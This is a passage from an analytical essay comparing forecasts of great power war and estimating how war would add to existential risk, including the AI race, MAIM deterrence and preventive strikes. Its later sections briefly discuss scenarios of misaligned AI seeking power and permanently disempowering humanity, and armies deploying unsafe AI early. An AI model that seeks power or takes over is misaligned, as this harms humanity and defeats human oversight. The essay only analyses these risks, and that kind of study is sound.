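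Some of the forecasts also contradict each other. The chance of a US–China war is put at 15% both before 2035 and before 2050, which would mean no risk in the fifteen years between. If the yearly risk implied by the 2035 forecast continued, the chance by 2050 would be about 35%. The forecasts probably conflict because different people answered the two questions, 575 for 2035 and only 60 for 2050. Forecasters may also expect the danger to come early. Metaculus users gave a median start date of November 2031 for a US–Russia war, assuming one happens by 2050.

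Combining the forecasts for individual pairs of countries gives a rough estimate for any great power war. If the three wars in the table are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.88, or 33%. The chance would be lower if one crisis could set off several of these wars, and higher if the two forecasts that end in 2035 were extended to 2050. The 33% estimate is close to Clare's 30%, although it rests on different people's judgements.

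But a 33% chance of a great power war is hard to reconcile with a 22% chance of a third world war. Together they imply that about two-thirds of great power wars would kill over 10 million people. Of the nine that began after 1815, only the two world wars killed that many. At that rate, a 33% chance of a great power war would mean a 7% chance of a world war. Nuclear weapons could justify a higher figure than 7%, but tripling it requires great confidence that leaders would fail to stop a war once it had begun.

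Samotsvety's numbers have a similar problem. The group gave 25% to a war at least as bad as the Second World War and 23.5% to any great power war, but was unsure whether the first kind of war had to be between great powers. If it did, the two forecasts are inconsistent, because a great power war of that size cannot be more likely than a great power war of any size. Otherwise, most of the 25% would probably have to come from wars that large without great powers on both sides, which are hard to imagine.

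### MacAskill's one in three

The philosopher William MacAskill also gave an estimate in a breakfast-show interview. Virgin Radio UK (2022) reported that he named "all out nuclear war" as the biggest threat and put the chance of it in the next few decades at "maybe something like one in three", but it is unclear whether his figure was for nuclear war or another event.

Taken literally, that estimate is far above others. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100. In March 2023, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance of global thermonuclear war by 2070, defined as three countries each detonating at least ten warheads outside their own territory, or two countries each detonating at least fifty.

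MacAskill more likely meant a great power war. The write-up quotes only the words "all out nuclear war", separately from the sentence with the probability, so he may have been talking about something broader. Two months earlier, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he had listed a third world war among the events in our lifetime that could shape the long-term future. One in three is also Clare's figure for a great power war by 2050, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that Clare had researched that subject full-time for the book. If this reading is right, MacAskill's number is probably not independent evidence for Clare's.

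Other sources also give odds of about one in three, but for different wars or periods. Founders Pledge gives a one in three chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War over the next hundred years, a figure that Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* cites to encourage research on the subject. According to the book review *Blundering to Armageddon*, a writer named Apps puts the chance of another world war within a decade at 30–35%. That is much higher than the Metaculus forecast, which covers a period more than twice as long.

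### What surveys measure

In the UN's Global Risk Report of September 2026, 36% of respondents expected the effects of large-scale war within a year, and 76% expected them within seven years. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities of war. If every respondent thought war had a 40% chance, they would all say they didn't expect it and the share would be zero, while at 60% the share would be 100%. A large-scale war also need not involve two great powers, and many people already feel the effects of the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

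A survey can avoid the first problem by asking each person for a probability. Bormann (2025) asked 210 social scientists how likely a conflict between Russia and any EU state was over the next five years. The median answer was 30% for a clash in which someone dies and 15% for a war. Bormann points out that both are far above the historical frequency of such conflicts. Some increase is reasonable while Russia is fighting on the EU's border, but forecasters on Metaculus gave a lower estimate. In October 2025 they put the chance of a war by 2035 between Russia and at least one NATO country, without the United States taking part, at 12.5%. That is less than half the social scientists' yearly rate for war.

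Clare also cites an older survey in which the Project for the Study of the 21st Century polled 50 experts. The median expert gave a 10% chance of war between the United States and China within 20 years, 12.5% for China and India, and 20% for NATO and Russia. The median estimate for a nuclear conflict that killed more than 80 million people was 5%. Clare gives these figures little weight because the report did not identify the experts, describe their past accuracy or define exactly what would count as a war.

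### Can anyone forecast decades ahead?

There is little evidence on whether long-range forecasts are accurate. Tetlock and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had not helped even in the short run. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, so a single rare event can change which group appears more accurate. Wars may also be harder to predict than these slow-moving subjects,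 because they can break out within weeks.

For questions about dates after 2030, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers, because rewarding accuracy could have meant waiting until 2100. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks of catastrophe and extinction. That might be a sign of good judgement, but Hadshar suggests that it might instead be because superforecasters are a small social group who know each other's opinions well. Nobody has yet tested superforecasters' accuracy over periods this long.

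Even the outcome in 2100 would be only weak evidence of whose estimate was best. A great power war would favour Clare's 45% over Samotsvety's 23.5% by less than two to one, and the absence of one would favour Samotsvety's estimate by only about 1.4 to one.

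## What does the probability change in arguments about the AI race and existential risk?

Even the higher estimates put the chance of a war that kills everyone this century at only about 1%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that great power war matters more as an "existential risk factor", meaning that it increases other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. He put total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. By that guess, the possibility of great power war adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk, far more than the 0.1% chance he gave of nuclear war directly causing an existential catastrophe.

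### Three ways war could add to the risk

Clare traced three routes from great power rivalry to existential catastrophe.

International tension can do harm without any fighting. 80,000 Hours points to the Cold War, when the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing a treaty against them in 1972, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people. Tension also hinders cooperation. In 2022, China pulled out of climate talks with the United States over Taiwan. With AI, governments afraid of falling behind may neglect safety. But tension can also speed up work on defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. Clare could not tell how large the net effect was and left the effects of tension without war out of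 the numerical model.

War itself could cause a catastrophe, through nuclear weapons or more destructive weapons that nobody has built yet. The main nuclear fear is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated about an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe one. Clare lowered that to perhaps 5% because scientists dispute the underlying research.

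After a war, a second disaster could also kill off the survivors, or the victor could impose a permanent dictatorship. Clare put the chance of each at about 1 in 10,000 if a war occurs. The dictatorship figure is a 1% chance of a global totalitarian takeover multiplied by a 1% chance that nobody could ever undo it. The second-disaster figure draws on Rodriguez's work, which shows how hard it is to wipe out a scattered population. If 80 separate groups survived and each had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600.

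Clare's total was 1–2% by 2100, close to Ord's figure. More than 99% of it came from future military technology, so the estimate depends almost entirely on guesses about weapons that do not exist yet.

### How much difference would a war make?

Total existential risk is an average of the risk in a world with a great power war and the risk in a world without one, weighted by how likely each world is. Subtracting the risk that would remain without war gives war's contribution:

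contribution = P(war) × (risk if war − risk if no war)

Suppose the chance of war this century is one in three, and existential risk is 20% with a war and 15% without. These numbers are invented. War then contributes a third of the 5-point difference, or about 1.7 percentage points. The total risk is 16.7%, so the example reproduces both of Ord's guesses.

Estimates of P(war) differ by about a factor of two, from Samotsvety's 23.5% to Clare's 45%. That range would move the contribution in the example from 1.2 points to 2.3. The difference between the two worlds is far less certain, as Clare's own inputs for future weapons show:

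| Step | Without a great power war | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative weapon | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone uses it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

If the first step is set at 50% and every other step at the bottom of its range, war raises the risk by 0.07 percentage points. At the top of every range, war raises the risk by 6.5 points, about 90 times as much. Better forecasts of war would narrow that gap only slightly.

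### War, or the tension behind it?

Even a well-measured difference in how often AI disasters happen in worlds with and without a great-power war would not prove that war was the cause. Tension makes governments more likely to fight and may separately lead them to rush AI, so AI disasters could be more common in worlds with wars even if the wars did not raise the risk.

The invented figures of 20% and 15% can arise in this way. Suppose tension is high in half of possible futures. In those futures, the chance of war is 50% and the chance of an AI disaster is 23.3%, whether or not war breaks out. In the calmer half, the chance of war is 16.7% and the chance of disaster is 10%. Three-quarters of the futures with a war are then tense, compared with three-eighths of those without. The risk of disaster is therefore 20% with a war and 15% without, but preventing the war while leaving the tension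 in place would not lower that risk.

Ord's thought experiment has the same ambiguity, because anyone who learned that the great powers would never fight would also learn that their relations were likely to be good. The distinction matters for policy because a crisis hotline might prevent a war without affecting an AI race, whereas an agreement to slow the race could reduce both dangers.

### Could an AI race start a war?

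AI could also make war more likely. Scholars of war describe a commitment problem that arises when one state is about to become much stronger than another. The rising state may promise not to use its new power, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Clare saw this problem in China's economic growth, and advanced AI could create it much faster. 80,000 Hours mentions that AI could bring rapid growth, new weapons and the ability to track or disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. A government that expected its rival to gain these advantages might strike first.

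*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this fear could promote stability. On its account, if any state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter the bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from espionage to missile strikes on data centres.

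The research organisation RAND published a commentary on the plan the same month, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* summarises the objections from RAND and two AI research institutes, which are that governments may be unable to see how far a rival has got, that the red lines are unclear, and that sabotage could escalate. The nuclear comparison is also weak at a crucial point, because a government retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM it must attack first, after judging from incomplete intelligence that a rival's research has gone too far.

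Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. They argue that the threat of sabotage exists whatever anyone thinks of it, and that the task is to make it stabilising. If they are right, forecasters should raise their estimates of the probability of war until the threat is stabilising, since a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could easily start a war.

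Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, were less alarmed. They examined three scenarios for a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That makes sense if AGI brings large military advantages, because the leader would then be best placed to win. But "low" could still mean an extra risk of half a percent a year, which would add almost 5% over a decade.

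According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state to get it will stay ahead. Convincing governments that AGI matters could therefore make war more likely.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how well founded such fears are. James Fearon argues there that AGI will not let any state reliably destroy a nuclear rival's arsenal in one strike. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off networks. Even a state with an enormous lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller points out that leaders may attack if they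 wrongly think a rival is close to a disarming strike. Covert sabotage is also hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Brundage's case seems stronger, since a government that fears attack has good reason to hide its progress, and a fast race without openness would combine the murkiness that worries Kreps with the corner-cutting that worries Brundage.

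Others want to reduce the motive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race. A government that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to go to war over it.

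### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

A great power war could also grow out of someone else's. In August 2026, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, modelled how civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states might lead to one as AI advances. Their direct chain follows a single conflict:

P(great power war) = rate of smaller conflicts × great power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

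Involvement is the chance that great powers back opposite sides, escalation is the chance that this pushes them towards fighting, and de-escalation is the chance that they defuse the crisis. Because the first term is a rate, the product is an expected number of wars rather than a probability. The most acute current case is the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines.

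The indirect chain covers the combined effect of many smaller wars on relations between great powers:

P(great power war) = instability effect × rate of great power crises × chance that a crisis becomes war

An instability effect of 1 means smaller wars make no difference, and a higher value means they add to the danger. They might do so by reshuffling alliances, spreading disinformation or giving armies a place to test weapons. In Ukraine, one AI system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

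Kempkey and colleagues expect advancing AI to worsen most of these terms. They rate increases in involvement, escalation and the instability effect as likely, and a decline in the ability to defuse crises as somewhat likely. These ratings cover only the direction of change, and the increase in war risk may be small. AI could also improve early warning, and cheap drones have so far helped defenders in Ukraine. They also warn against double-counting, because the spread of AI weapons drives several of their pathways.

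The paper's main test case is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars led to no war between the superpowers. It credits this to crisis management under constant strain. American warning systems, for example, gave 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. Leaders usually had hours to respond to a crisis, and AI may leave them far less time. But this record covers only the United States and the Soviet Union. The Korean War began as a civil war, so if it counts as a great power war, at least one local conflict has escalated directly into a war between great powers.

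Kempkey and colleagues also consider whether smaller wars could make people lose control of AI. Armies under pressure might deploy unsafe systems early and hand them decisions that humans used to make. They call this their most speculative claim. A great power war would presumably create the same pressures among the states with the most advanced AI, which is a good reason to expect the difference in Ord's formula to be positive.

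### MacAskill's 3%

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated a chance of around 3% that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, takes over this century. He also wrote that "most of the risk we face" comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Eli Lifland, a Samotsvety forecaster, read that second statement as a claim about AI takeover, though MacAskill may have meant catastrophic risk in general.

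Lifland thought 3% was far too low and gave 35%, using a six-step argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

The first three numbers are the chances that people can build highly capable, goal-directed AI by 2100, that they have strong incentives to do so, and that keeping it from seeking power is hard. The last three are the chances that such systems cause over $1 trillion of damage, that they go on to disempower humanity permanently, and that this is an existential catastrophe. None of the steps requires a war. Lifland agreed that MacAskill's remark could be true under a loose definition of cold war, but thought it misrepresented how a takeover would probably happen.

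The 3% and 35% estimates may differ less in the part that depends on war than in the rest. Most of the 3% depends on war, so that part is between 1.5 and 3 percentage points. Lifland said that not much of the 35% depended on war, but even a twentieth of it would be 1.75 points.

MacAskill's remark is also weaker evidence about war than it sounds, because an existential catastrophe can happen in a future with a war without the war causing it. In the first invented example, 40% of existential risk lies in futures with a war, but making war impossible would remove only 10% of the total risk. Counting cold wars as wars increases the share of risk in futures with a war, and forecasts of great power war do not cover cold wars.

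MacAskill has since come to expect advanced AI much sooner. Lifland inferred that in 2022 MacAskill saw about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI arriving this century, which would make takeover about 9% likely if it did. In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that human-level AI within three to five years was a serious possibility, and that a century of technological change could follow within a decade. If the 9% stayed the same, his 3% estimate for takeover this century would have to rise. MacAskill also worried that crises would move too fast for governments to think them through. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day, and Robert Kennedy believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the American side would probably have taken bigger risks.

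In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill treated AI takeover largely as a problem of AI design. An AI trained to avoid risk might accept a modest, certain payment rather than gamble on seizing power. He also argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single country to do so. Such a coalition would still exclude China, so it would not solve the commitment problem.

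### A century or a decade?

A great power war in 2070 cannot affect how people build AI in the 2030s. If advanced AI arrives within a decade, the relevant probability is the chance of war in that decade. Clare's two-hypothesis model puts it at

0.35 × (1 − 0.98^10) + 0.65 × (1 − 0.996^10) ≈ 9%

Replacing one in three with 9% in the first invented example cuts war's contribution from 1.7 percentage points to 0.45.

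The true probability could well be higher, since the model doesn't account for current events or the AI race. In November 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of a US–China war alone before 2035 at 15%. If an AI race doubled the yearly risk under both of Clare's hypotheses, the ten-year probability would be 17%.

A war over Taiwan in the next decade could also delay American and Chinese AI projects for years, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and a war there could halt production. If researchers used that time to make AI safer, the war might lower existential risk on balance. But governments would keep the chips they already had and would rush to put them to military use. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

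### Is preventing war the best use of effort?

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount. Easing great power tension would help with conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies, and this breadth partly makes up for the difficulty. Clare concludes that working on war makes sense mainly for people who would be at least two or three times more effective there, but calls the calculation very rough.

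The current probability of war matters a great deal when comparing equal proportional cuts in risk, but not when comparing equal cuts in percentage points. With existential risk 5 percentage points higher in a world with a great power war than in one without, cutting the chance of war by one point lowers existential risk by 0.05 points, whether the chance started at 20% or 45%. Cutting an existential risk from AI directly by one point would do 20 times as much. Cutting the chance of war by a tenth of its value lowers existential risk by about 0.17 points if that chance is one in three, but by less than 0.05 points if it is 9%.

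War prevention is also a crowded field. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people work on great power war in the American government, think tanks and universities, compared with an earlier 80,000 Hours count of about 400 working on existential risks from AI. It is often unclear which policies would help. A government that unilaterally cuts its military budget might ease tension, but it would be more likely to lose to a worse regime if war came anyway.
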